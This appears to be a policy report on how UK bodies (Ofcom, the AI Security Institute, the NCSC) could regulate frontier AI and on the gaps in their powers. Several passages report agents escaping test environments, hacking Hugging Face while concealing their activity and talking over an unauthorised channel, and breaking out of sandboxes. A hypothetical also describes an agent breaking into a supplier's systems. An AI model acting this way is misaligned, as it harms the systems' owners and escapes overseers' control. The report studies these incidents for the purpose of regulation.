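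Access to the inside of a model is a harder problem for both bodies. The Institute's staff have tested models without safeguards and given them extra training, experience that Ofcom's staff do not appear to have. But companies do not tell the Institute how they train their leading models. If a frontier AI law required developers to disclose their training methods, neither body would have much practice in checking those disclosures.

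Ofcom's strength is running investigations. Its technical staff work with lawyers on evidence that the company will see and may challenge before a tribunal. The Institute, by contrast, tries to keep its tests secret from developers. A regulator that fined a developer based on such a test would have to reveal enough of the test for the developer to answer the case, and might then need to build a new test.

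Writing binding rules takes a different kind of technical knowledge. Ofcom can require companies to use automated tools that scan content or profile users, but only for certain duties. Ofcom explained that in some cases it must first consider how accurate, effective and free from bias the technology is. An engineer's measurements can therefore become part of the legal justification for a rule, and a company that objects to the rule will have its own engineers check those measurements for mistakes. The Institute has never had to defend a recommendation in court, because its recommendations are not binding.

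## Where the two remits meet and how the bodies work together

Ofcom and the AI Security Institute work together mostly through informal contact. Their interests overlap on harm to people who use chatbots and on cyber-attacks against the networks Ofcom regulates. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) connects them on cyber security by turning evidence about new threats into advice that Ofcom expects companies to follow.

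### Formal and informal links

In its June 2026 AI strategy, Ofcom wrote that it works closely with the Institute to support "knowledge exchange around shared interests including AI safety". It also works with the Institute and the NCSC to follow the development of technical standards. Ofcom did not mention a memorandum of understanding with the Institute, staff secondments or terms for sharing data.

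Ofcom has a more formal arrangement with other regulators. It is a founding member of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where it works to a published annual plan with the competition, financial and data protection regulators. In the year to March 2026 the forum concentrated on AI agents, and in October 2025 it held an event on cyber security and new technologies. The Institute is not a member, and membership would not give it any powers because the forum has none of its own.

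In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked the minister Kanishka Narayan how Britain manages AI risks "upstream", while developers are still designing and building a system. According to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he replied that the Institute "often speaks to representatives in Ofcom", as he did himself. The aim was to make sure Ofcom used its functions early, as well as after a product's release.

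He gave no example, but if the Institute warned that a new model was unusually good at writing fraudulent adverts, Ofcom could ask a social network planning to use the model whether it had updated its risk assessment. Ofcom could not stop the developer from finishing the model or selling it to someone else. Chakrabarti also asked which regulators could block a risky system before anyone used it. Narayan named only the conditions that data protection law sets for automated decisions, and said that most regulators check compliance after release.

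Informal contact is quick and suits two bodies that are still learning about the same technology. But no Act requires the Institute to tell Ofcom about a dangerous finding, or Ofcom to explain what it did with one. In February Narayan was also responsible for online safety, so he could bring the two bodies together himself, but since July they have answered to different departments.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". Narayan had told the committee in February that he had not seen a single review of the gaps across all AI regulation. He had found one gap, involving chatbots, by looking at online safety alone.

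### The April 2026 letter

The clearest example of the two bodies' work complementing each other came after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The Institute tested the model's ability to hack and published the results. On 21 April Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services, which are organisations with security duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Those Ofcom supervises include internet exchange points, where networks connect, and companies that run parts of the domain name system, which computers use to find websites.

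In the letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Natalie Black (2026), Ofcom's group director for infrastructure and connectivity, wrote that the Institute's evaluation had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any model it had assessed before. She called this a clear escalation and told operators to assess and act on the risks from frontier models, in line with their existing duties. She said they should follow the NCSC's latest advice on frontier AI and take measures consistent with its Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of security outcomes against which an organisation can judge its defences. Ofcom would contact them later to check their progress.

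Each body supplied something the others lacked. The Institute had the expertise to measure what the model could do, the NCSC knew how to defend a network against it, and Ofcom knew which companies to write to and had legal authority over their security. A company could ignore the Institute's blog post without consequence, but if it ignored Ofcom's letter and then suffered an attack, it would have to justify its precautions to the regulator.

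The letter also went out quickly, two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, because Black was relying on existing duties and did not need to write new ones. Ministers had sent an open letter to business leaders the week before.

Ofcom then considered whether its own rules might discourage operators from using AI in cyber security. Operators have to understand and oversee their security controls, which is difficult when a control is an AI system that cannot reliably explain its decisions. In June Ofcom was asking operators how they used AI in cyber security and whether regulation put them off. Attackers have no such rules to follow, so operators could be worse off if regulation made them too cautious about AI.

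The Mythos case is encouraging, but it was an easy test of co-operation. The Institute had published its results, so nobody had to decide whether Ofcom could see confidential information. In its letter, Ofcom also only told the model's potential victims to improve their defences, and it asked nothing of Anthropic.

### Subjects both bodies study

Both bodies study people's emotional reliance on chatbots. The Institute's trends report of December 2025 found that about a third of the British adults it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year. Ofcom's 2026 survey asked children. The results are hard to compare because the surveys used different questions, though the two bodies could easily have agreed on a shared set.

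The Institute has done the larger experiment on persuasion, a 2025 study of political opinions involving nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. The study found that extra training could make a chatbot considerably more persuasive, and that the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. Ofcom approaches the subject through its work on media literacy, which includes people's ability to judge what they read.

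AI-made images of child sexual abuse concern both Ofcom and the Institute's criminal misuse team. Ofcom also works on them with regulators abroad through the Global Online Safety Regulators Network. They are difficult to study because making one is a crime, which a tester who asks a model for such an image risks committing unless the law authorises the test. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that this was the one area where the government had thought it particularly important to make clear that model developers would have a distinct criminal liability.

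The criminal misuse team also studies fraud. Ofcom's interest is narrower, because it can act only against services that carry the fraudster's posts or adverts. The table gives examples of what either body's tests might find and who could have acted on each finding under the law in December 2026.

| Finding | Who could act | What they could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| A companion chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it | Ofcom, for some harm to children on a regulated service | Standalone chatbots, and lawful conversations with adults |
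| A chatbot changes voters' minds with false claims | Ofcom, if a foreign state's illegal campaign appears on a regulated service | Lawful persuasion, even when it is inaccurate |
| An image generator makes child abuse images | The police, and Ofcom if the images appear on a regulated service | For Ofcom, private use of a standalone generator |
| A model writes convincing messages for fraudsters | The police, and Ofcom if the messages appear on a regulated service | For Ofcom, messages that the fraudster sends by email or text |

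In each of these cases the Institute could only pass its finding to the developer, ministers, the police or Ofcom.

### Passing on confidential results

The Institute can easily share a published result with Ofcom, but sharing the result of a confidential test is harder. Suppose the Institute finds that an unreleased model readily writes fraudulent adverts, and learns from the developer that a social network is about to adopt the model. Ofcom would want to know, but it is unclear whether the Institute may share this information.

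No Act sets out what the Institute may do with its results, so whether it can share them with Ofcom depends largely on what it promised the developer. If the developer consents, the Institute can share them. If the Institute promised to keep results within the government, it probably could not give them to Ofcom, because Ofcom is not a government department. A developer can sue for breach of confidence. Judges sometimes accept that a disclosure was in the public interest, but relying on that for routine co-operation is risky.

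Ofcom probably could not use an information notice to make the Institute hand over the result either, because an Act normally binds the Crown only if Parliament says so or clearly implies it. The Crown includes government departments, and the Institute is part of one.

Ofcom could instead demand the developer's own test results, provided they related to online safety. But it would first need to know what to ask for, and even a hint from the Institute might break a promise of confidentiality. The developer would also soon guess where the hint had come from, and might then give the Institute less access to its next model.

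Ofcom can share information with the Institute more easily than the Institute can share it with Ofcom, but only for certain purposes. Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 generally forbids Ofcom to disclose what it has learned about a business through its powers, unless the business consents. One exception covers disclosures that help Ofcom do its job. Ofcom could therefore probably show the Institute's scientists some evidence from an investigation and ask them to explain it, but it could not pass on a company's documents just because the Institute would find them useful for research.

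Parliament often allows public bodies to share information by creating an information gateway, a clause that sets out which bodies may share what, and why. A gateway between the Institute and Ofcom would make sharing lawful, but developers might tell the Institute less if they knew that a regulator could read the results.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ofcom will gain a larger role in AI infrastructure if the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becomes law. The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill amends the 2018 regulations that Ofcom relied on in its April letter. Those regulations already apply to sectors such as energy, transport, water and health, and to online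 marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

The bill adds data centres, and Ofcom has been preparing to regulate them. As introduced, the bill covered centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own use. Any centre in Britain large enough to train a frontier model would easily qualify.

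These duties concern the security of the data centre. Ofcom could ask whether the operator had protected its network against intruders or had a plan for a power failure, but not what a customer's model could do or whether the customer had tested it. The operator often would not know, because it rents out computers and does not inspect what runs on them.

Operators would also have to report more incidents, and quickly. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes an initial notification within 24 hours of the organisation becoming aware of an incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both the regulator and the NCSC would receive the notifications. An organisation would have to report a significant breach of its systems even if its service was still working. Data centres and some technology companies would also have to warn customers likely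 to have been harmed by the incident.

In October 2026 the government proposed using the bill to deal with dangers from AI itself. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. They would also explore ways to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against loss of control over AI systems. A near miss might be an agent that obtained a hospital's passwords but did not use them. Reporting this could be very useful, because the next agent to obtain the passwords might use them.

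On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers planned to consult industry and add detail through regulations. They also proposed to limit information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States.

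The amendment may reach further than that description suggests. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Elle Smith (2026) argued that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests. Companies that refused could face sanctions. Smith objected that Parliament had little time to examine such a large change, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. She cited research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States.

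Her complaint about scrutiny is reasonable, since the government tabled the clause almost a year after introducing the bill. The figure on delays is weaker evidence against the clause, because those delays happened when Britain had no frontier AI law and so must have had other causes.

It is also unclear how many developers the clause would affect. Smith wrote that a developer could come within the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. As introduced, the bill let regulators designate a supplier as critical only if an incident affecting it could seriously disrupt an essential service. A developer whose chatbot an electricity company used only to draft emails would not meet that test, but one whose model the company relied on to balance supply and demand on the grid might. If ministers used the clause widely, they would gain some of the powers that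 people want from a frontier AI law. But because the bill is about essential services, a dangerous model that no such service relied on might not be covered.

In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were separately exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Such a power would go well beyond incident reporting, because it could keep a model from users altogether.

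The bill was close to completion in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. Both Houses must agree on the text before it can become law. A Lords committee had criticised the bill a week before the Commons debate. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the National Resilience Committee wanted cyber regulation to cover more organisations, and regulators to have enough resources to enforce it. Resources matter for Ofcom, which would take on data centres while preparing to regulate chatbots.

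### Preparing for incidents with AI agents

The government's concern about agents followed a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Chi Onwurah described the incident in her September letter for the House of Commons science committee, and asked the government what reporting requirements applied in such cases and whether they were adequate.

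In his September statement, Narayan said that hundreds of agents had co-ordinated over several days in one incident, and that in another an agent had used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. He also disclosed that all the organisations the agents attacked had met the cyber security standards in their own countries, which counts against a policy that relies on stronger defences. The controls that would probably have prevented the incidents were the responsibility of the developers and the Institute, which ran the tests, not of the victims.

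The NCSC has the central role in the government's response. It is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. It advises organisations on security and helps them deal with serious attacks, but it cannot fine them. In August it published advice on using AI agents safely. The government is considering adding protections for autonomous systems to the Cyber Assessment Framework, a planned statutory code of practice or the NCSC's technical guidance. The Institute will supply evidence for that work.

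The NCSC's framework may prove a more dependable link between the Institute and Ofcom than their conversations. If the Institute showed that agents could defeat a common security measure, the NCSC could change the framework, and Ofcom could then expect operators to meet the new standard. The Institute would not need to give Ofcom a developer's secrets. But this would affect only the companies Ofcom regulates, and the NCSC would need time to revise its advice.

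The government has also committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say how the money would be divided. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Phil Muncaster (2026) reported that DCMS, the NCSC and the Institute would work together on ways to contain such incidents. Ofcom was not among them, although DCMS oversees it and it regulates the companies that own many of the networks an agent would use.

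If an agent that a company was testing in California broke into a data centre near London once the bill's duties were in force, the operator would have 24 hours from noticing the break-in to notify Ofcom and the NCSC. The NCSC might help the operator remove the agent, and the Institute might try to explain the agent's behaviour if the developer shared the model and its records. Ofcom could examine whether the operator's security was good enough and fine the operator if it was not. Whether anyone in Britain could order the developer to stop the test would depend on the October amendment and the regulations that followed it.

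The time limit for reporting also starts only when the operator becomes aware of the intrusion. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal had taken months to detect and disclose. She argued that mandatory reporting would achieve little unless companies also monitored their agents while they were running.

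## Which powers a frontier AI law would have to create

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 general election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July made a similar commitment. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State at DSIT, said a bill would follow in 2025, but the government had still not introduced one by October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

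*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The reorganisation of Whitehall probably made agreement harder. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that they had still not decided where parts of the abolished technology department would go.

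The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents escaped from tests and attacked real organisations, revived the debate. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that by early September peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, including an AI "kill switch". Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, then asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in the Commons about Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from the Institute. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The expert in the headline, Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI threatening human survival within ten years at more than 10%.

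### The letter and the four principles

In their letter to Burnham of 29 November, the Institute's directors wrote that companies' use of AI to build their next models was already speeding up development. They did not know how far this would go, but one possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement. They said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

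Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee the next day that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Byrne's transcript. Part of that rise may come from victims getting better at recognising such attacks. He then set out four principles for an international agreement:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
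- **Transparency:** developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps by working inside the companies.
- **AI for good:** developers build AI for purposes such as medicine and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

None of these is law. Burnham wants other countries to agree to them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said that until then he was asking companies to be transparent and offering them the Institute's help with evaluation. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

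The government has not announced a frontier AI bill. The only bill in the Prime Minister's announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. His main worry was that Britain might lose access to the newest models. Burnham's business secretary therefore does not want to write the Prime Minister's third principle into British law, at least on testing before release.

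### What Parliament would have to decide first

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, names ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. It is the most complete list of what is missing. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that his principles echoed many of the committee's own.

Britain has not defined which harms from AI are unacceptable or how much risk it would tolerate, and this gap affects all the others. A threshold might, for example, bar companies from releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent. Without such a threshold, an official with the power to stop a release would have no consistent basis for using that power. A vague standard such as "safe enough" would leave the decision to whoever held the post. The committee thought that government should decide which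 risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision, with researchers advising.

The other nine gaps concern powers to see what developers are doing, check what they say, stop them, and put right the harm they cause.

### Powers to see

The committee found that Britain lacks a statutory power to obtain access to models. An Act creating one would have to define "access" to include what the Institute now negotiates for, such as versions without safeguards and the model's written reasoning. It would also have to allow enough time for testing.

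Parliament would have to decide when the right to access begins. If it began only when a company prepared a public release, it would not cover a model that the company used internally or supplied only to a few chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

Britain also has no general rule requiring developers to report incidents. If a model escapes from a test and steals personal data, data protection law may require a report to the Information Commissioner, normally within 72 hours. The developer does not have to report the escape if the model steals no personal data. Rough noted that OpenAI's agents took steps to conceal their activity when they broke into Hugging Face. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so a duty to report would work much better alongside a duty to keep detailed records of what agents do.

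### Powers to check

If a developer claims that its monitoring catches nearly all of its agents' attempts to misbehave, no British body can insist on checking. Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since a full description of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. But a law could let an official examiner read the full version and judge whether the redactions were justified.

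A frontier AI law could also copy Ofcom's power to obtain an outside expert's report at the company's expense, and apply it to a developer's safety claims.

Some claims are hard to check even with the company's help. A visiting inspector cannot easily tell how much computing power went into a training run, or whether the model she is shown is the one the company uses. In his October statement, Narayan said the government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help with verification. Chips that reliably recorded their own use might eventually show how much computing power a training run used, but a law passed in the next year or two would have to rely mainly on documents, tests and interviews.

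The committee separately criticised the lack of safety evidence before release. A duty to provide this evidence would apply even to a company that had said nothing about safety, whereas verification can only test claims a company has made. A strict version of this duty would resemble the rules for medicines, under which a manufacturer normally needs a licence before selling a new drug. In a lighter version, a developer would file its evidence some weeks before release and could go ahead unless the regulator objected. This would cause less delay, but it would achieve little unless the regulator had the power to object and could read a long technical file quickly.

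### Powers to stop

The committee wants controls on training and on what companies do with a model internally before release, including enforceable containment rules. This is the biggest departure from existing British AI regulation, which mostly applies once someone uses a product. The case for these controls has become much stronger this year, because a law that applied only from release would have covered neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the internal work that worried the Institute's directors.

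A rule on internal use might require a company to notify the regulator before it lets a new model write code for its successor, or to keep its most capable agents off the open internet. Both requirements would be intrusive. Leading developers use their models for most of their programming, so a badly written rule could require them to notify the regulator every few hours.

The committee also found that no one has adequate power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model. Halting a model that runs on its developer's own computers is technically easy, because the developer can switch off access. Designing the legal power is harder. An emergency order has to be fast, which means acting on incomplete evidence, so it would need a short time limit and a quick appeal. Ofcom's existing powers under the Online Safety Act are too slow to serve as a template.

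Ministers have one power of last resort, which is to make emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can use it if an event threatening serious damage to human welfare in the UK has happened or is about to happen, and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Ministers chose not to use this power even for Covid-19, and it would be very hard to justify for a model that testers only suspected of being dangerous.

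No order can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, so the committee asked for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. That probably means requiring more evidence and a higher standard before publication.

### Powers to remedy

The last two gaps that the Joint Committee on Human Rights identified concern liability. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue, but may struggle to work out which company was at fault and to prove it. The committee also found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass their liability on to the businesses that use their models. A two-person company that rents a model for its companion app may have signed a contract that makes it responsible for almost everything the model does, although it cannot examine how the developer trained it. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

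Burnham's four principles mention neither compensation nor whistleblowers. Employees are often the first to know about a problem. According to UK Parliament, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the business committee on 13 October that they had left over safety concerns.

British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to health or safety. A researcher's warning that her employer has cut its safety testing from six weeks to one may not fit any of these categories, because no law requires six weeks of testing. New duties on developers would therefore help whistleblowers indirectly, by giving them a breach to report. A law could also protect staff who report a serious risk even if no rule has been broken, and could name an official body to receive their warnings.

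### Who can do what today

The table shows the position in early December 2026. It leaves out the powers that ministers are still consulting on and those in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

| Function | Ofcom | AI Security Institute | What no one can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set acceptable levels of risk | Writes codes on illegal content and children's safety (Online Safety Act) | Advises ministers | Set binding limits for frontier models |
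| Get access to a model | Can order a test of a regulated service and watch it (section 100) | Tests models when developers agree | Compel access to an unreleased model to test its dangers |
| Learn about incidents | Receives reports from some network operators (2018 security regulations) | Hears what developers choose to say | Make a developer report every serious loss of control |
| Check safety claims | Can require an expert's report on compliance with the Act (section 104) | Checks claims when developers co-operate | Order an independent check of a frontier developer's claims |
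| Require evidence before release | Can demand a regulated service's risk assessment, but does not approve it | Can ask for evidence | Make release depend on evidence of safety |
| Limit training and internal use | No power | Can recommend limits | Impose limits because a model is dangerous |
| Pause a model | Can order changes to a regulated service that breaks the Act, or ask a court to restrict it (sections 133 and 144 to 147) | Can recommend a pause | Order a developer to suspend a model, except perhaps in a national emergency |
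| Prevent publication of weights | No power | Can advise against it | Block publication on safety grounds |
| Provide compensation | Can fine companies, but the money goes to the Treasury | No power | Order compensation without a court case |
| Protect whistleblowers | Can receive reports about the sectors it regulates | Can listen, but has no statutory role | Guarantee protection for a warning about lawful but risky conduct |

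Everything in the Institute's column depends on consent, and almost everything in Ofcom's depends on a regulated service or a network operator being involved.

### One model from training to misuse

Imagine a developer called Calder, with its staff and computers in Manchester, so that nobody has to worry about foreign law.

Suppose a company called Calder starts training a frontier model. The AI Security Institute can ask about its plans, but Calder can refuse to answer. The Information Commissioner can demand answers if the training data includes personal information, and can order Calder to stop using that information. Such an order might halt the training in practice, but only because Calder had breached data protection law. Nobody has the power to halt it on the grounds that the model could be dangerous.

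Calder's engineers then use the finished model to write code for its successor. The Institute can again ask what is happening, but no public body has the power to make Calder answer questions about the risks or stop the work. A minister alarmed by the Institute's letter could only telephone the chief executive to raise concerns.

Calder gives the Institute two weeks to test the model before release. The testers get past its safeguards and obtain useful advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. They ask Calder to delay. Calder replies that the advice is available in textbooks and keeps to its launch date. The Institute can tell ministers, but no one has the power to make Calder fix the safeguards or allow a third week of testing. Emergency regulations are the only conceivable way to stop the launch, and to make them ministers would have to show that an emergency was about to happen.

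Calder releases the model as a standalone chatbot that cannot search the web, share conversations or make pornographic images, so the chatbot is outside the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can ask Calder about online safety for a research report, and can probably compel an answer, but it cannot stop the release. The Institute can buy a subscription and test the chatbot like any other customer. If ministers make the regulations they are now consulting on, Calder will have to assess the risk of illegal content, but it still won't need permission to launch.

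A user then asks the chatbot for bomb-making instructions and gets them. The user may have committed a terrorism offence by collecting the instructions, so the police can investigate and ask a judge to make Calder hand over the conversation. Ofcom can ask how the safeguards failed, but it cannot fine Calder or order it to fix them. The planned regulations should let Ofcom do both, and this is the only stage at which they would make a large difference. If the user posts the instructions on a social network and the network fails in its duties, Ofcom can already act against it.

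Finally, Calder lets the chatbot act as an agent. A customer asks it to find the cheapest supplier of steel bolts, and it breaks into a manufacturer's computers to read a confidential price list. The Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre can ask Calder for its records. The police can compel Calder to hand them over when investigating a crime. But the hacking offence requires a person who knew that the access was unauthorised, and neither the customer nor Calder's staff knew of the break-in. The manufacturer could sue Calder and ask a court for an injunction to prevent another break-in, but no regulator can order Calder to switch the agent off.

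If the agent had instead broken into an internet exchange point that Ofcom supervises, Ofcom could have demanded information from the exchange and fined it for any weakness in its security. The exchange would have had the clearest legal duty of the companies involved, even though it was the victim.

### Developers abroad

If Calder moved to California, every new power would be weaker. The business committee said that firms headquartered in the United States and China build most of the leading models, beyond UK jurisdiction. This slightly overstates the problem, because the Online Safety Act already applies to foreign companies with enough of a link to Britain, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, although its parent company is American. Constantin reported Byrne's view that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

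Conditions on selling a model in Britain could regulate a good deal of what a foreign developer does in its own laboratory. Parliament could bar companies from selling a frontier model in Britain unless they have given an official body access to it, reported serious incidents and followed rules on internal testing. British inspectors could not enter a laboratory in California without the developer's consent, but they could refuse to accept evidence they had no way to check. The developer would then have to choose between letting them in and losing its British customers.

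Whether a developer complied or left would depend on how much it wanted British customers. Reynolds fears that developers would leave and Britain would end up with rules and "no one to regulate", as Constantin summarised his argument. No one knows how a leading developer would respond, because Britain has never imposed such rules on one. A company is less likely to leave over a duty to report incidents, which costs it little, than over a licence that could delay a launch by months.

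A UK law that sets conditions on sale would not cover a company's most capable model if the company kept it for its own research, however dangerous that research was. Only the government of the country where the company works, or an international agreement, could regulate that research, which is one reason the committee also wants a global convention on AI safety.

### Models that anyone can download

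Open-weight models pose a different problem. The committee wrote that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of them, and that they are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. If a model released in China turned out to be good at attacking hospitals, an order to its developer would not affect the copies already on British computers.

Parliament could still regulate businesses that offer or host such a model, including a British company that provides it to the public as a chatbot and a cloud provider that rents out the computers it runs on. Parliament could also make it a crime to supply a particular version. These rules would affect companies that want to obey the law but would have little effect on a criminal with the weights on a hard drive.

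Open-weight models also limit what a pause on a closed model can achieve. The Institute found in July that the best of them were only four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. If that gap holds, stopping one developer from releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills might delay the danger by about half a year. That would give hospitals and banks time to fix many of the weaknesses the model could exploit, provided somebody had told them what it could do.

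## The case for extending Ofcom and other existing regulators

If Parliament created new powers over frontier models, giving them to an existing regulator would probably be the quickest way to put them to use. It would also fit the government's general policy of leaving most AI to each sector's regulator. Ofcom is the strongest candidate, although nobody appears to have proposed it in public.

### The argument for point-of-use regulation

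In April 2026 an MP asked the government about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the government wanted to regulate "the vast majority of AI systems" at the point of use, according to Hansard.

Narayan had explained the reasoning in February to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Equality law, data protection law and other existing rules apply to AI as they do to older statistical methods. A bank that discriminates against black loan applicants breaks the law whether it relied on a language model, a simple formula or a prejudiced manager. He also thought that governments regulate better when they start from a particular harm. A health regulator already knows what a dangerous mistake in a patient's notes looks like, while a general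 AI regulator would have to learn this.

Most regulators check a product only after its release. Narayan said the Institute's pre-release testing made up for this and called the combination "an appropriate starting position".

Baroness Chakrabarti disagreed. She compared AI to medicines, which can do great good or great damage and have their own regulator in every developed country. Narayan thought AI was much more like the internet. Dame Chi Onwurah, who worked at Ofcom when Britain chose not to regulate the internet, had already given a reason to distrust that comparison in a Commons debate in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). She said the aim had been to support innovation, but large companies had largely taken over the internet, and it was less innovative and less safe than people might want.

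The point-of-use argument works well for loans and patients' notes but badly for harm during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, because no sector's regulator was supervising that test. The phrase "vast majority" also allows for exceptions, and the MP had asked about the systems most likely to be among them. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie accepted point-of-use regulation for some issues but wanted to add compulsory safety testing of the models themselves. He wrote that companies had already promised such testing in voluntary commitments in Seoul, so the government could start by enforcing those.

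### How far ministers have moved

On 8 July the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked Narayan whether it was satisfactory that the Institute could not force companies to hand over their models (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Narayan replied that the result mattered more than the legal mechanism. He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had used a law to obtain access to models before release, and that Britain had obtained it through expertise. He saw no clear reason to abandon a method that worked, but he did not rule out legislation "at some point".

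He went further a month later, telling Reuters that the government would "of course" look at regulation if it became a better way to secure testing before release, according to ITPro's *Reports*. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

This is a change of tone more than of policy. Narayan never committed to compulsory testing, and on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposed it outright.

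Events have weakened the argument Narayan made in July. He himself called Britain's access "very tenuous", and within three months Anthropic had withheld one model and the White House had asked two companies to hold back others. His comparison with other countries is also less convincing now. ITPro noted that parts of the European Union's AI Act requiring model testing had come into effect by early August, although a duty to test does not necessarily give a government access before release.

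### What three regulators said about gaps

Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission gave evidence together to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. Lord Alton, who was chairing, asked whether there was anything that none of them covered.

Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that no gaps immediately came to mind, because the other two bodies cover the whole economy. He mentioned "edge cases" such as chatbots and image generators, some of which had turned out to fall outside Ofcom's remit. His later answers revealed larger gaps. Ofcom had no power over lawful misinformation shown to adults, and he knew of no British body that did. It also had no powers over the "upstream layer", where developers build models, which was one reason it valued its contact with the Institute.

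Chakrabarti asked whether any of the three could approve or refuse a new AI product, and none could. William Malcolm of the ICO said organisations must consult his office about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that it had "no veto as such".

The ICO comes closest to regulating development, because training a model often involves personal data. It was also about to gain powers to compel witnesses and to make companies pay for technical reports. But Malcolm acknowledged that questions remained about how to regulate the underlying models. People can ask a company to delete their data, for example, but the company may be unable to remove it from a trained model. The ICO's remit is also limited to personal data. If a company trained a biology model entirely on protein sequences, the ICO would probably have no grounds to examine it, even if the model could help someone design a toxin.

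Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, said that healthcare was well regulated but social security was not. She described an attempt by the tax authority to find people who had left the country and were still claiming child benefit. In 63% of the cases, the claimant had not left permanently. She said her commission had strong powers to investigate discrimination but lacked the staff and money to use them fully.

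The regulators were cautious about a co-ordinating body, although Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that they favoured one. Breeze said that if such a body existed, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters in which Ofcom had expertise. Stephenson said the government should first give existing regulators enough money to do their jobs and work together.

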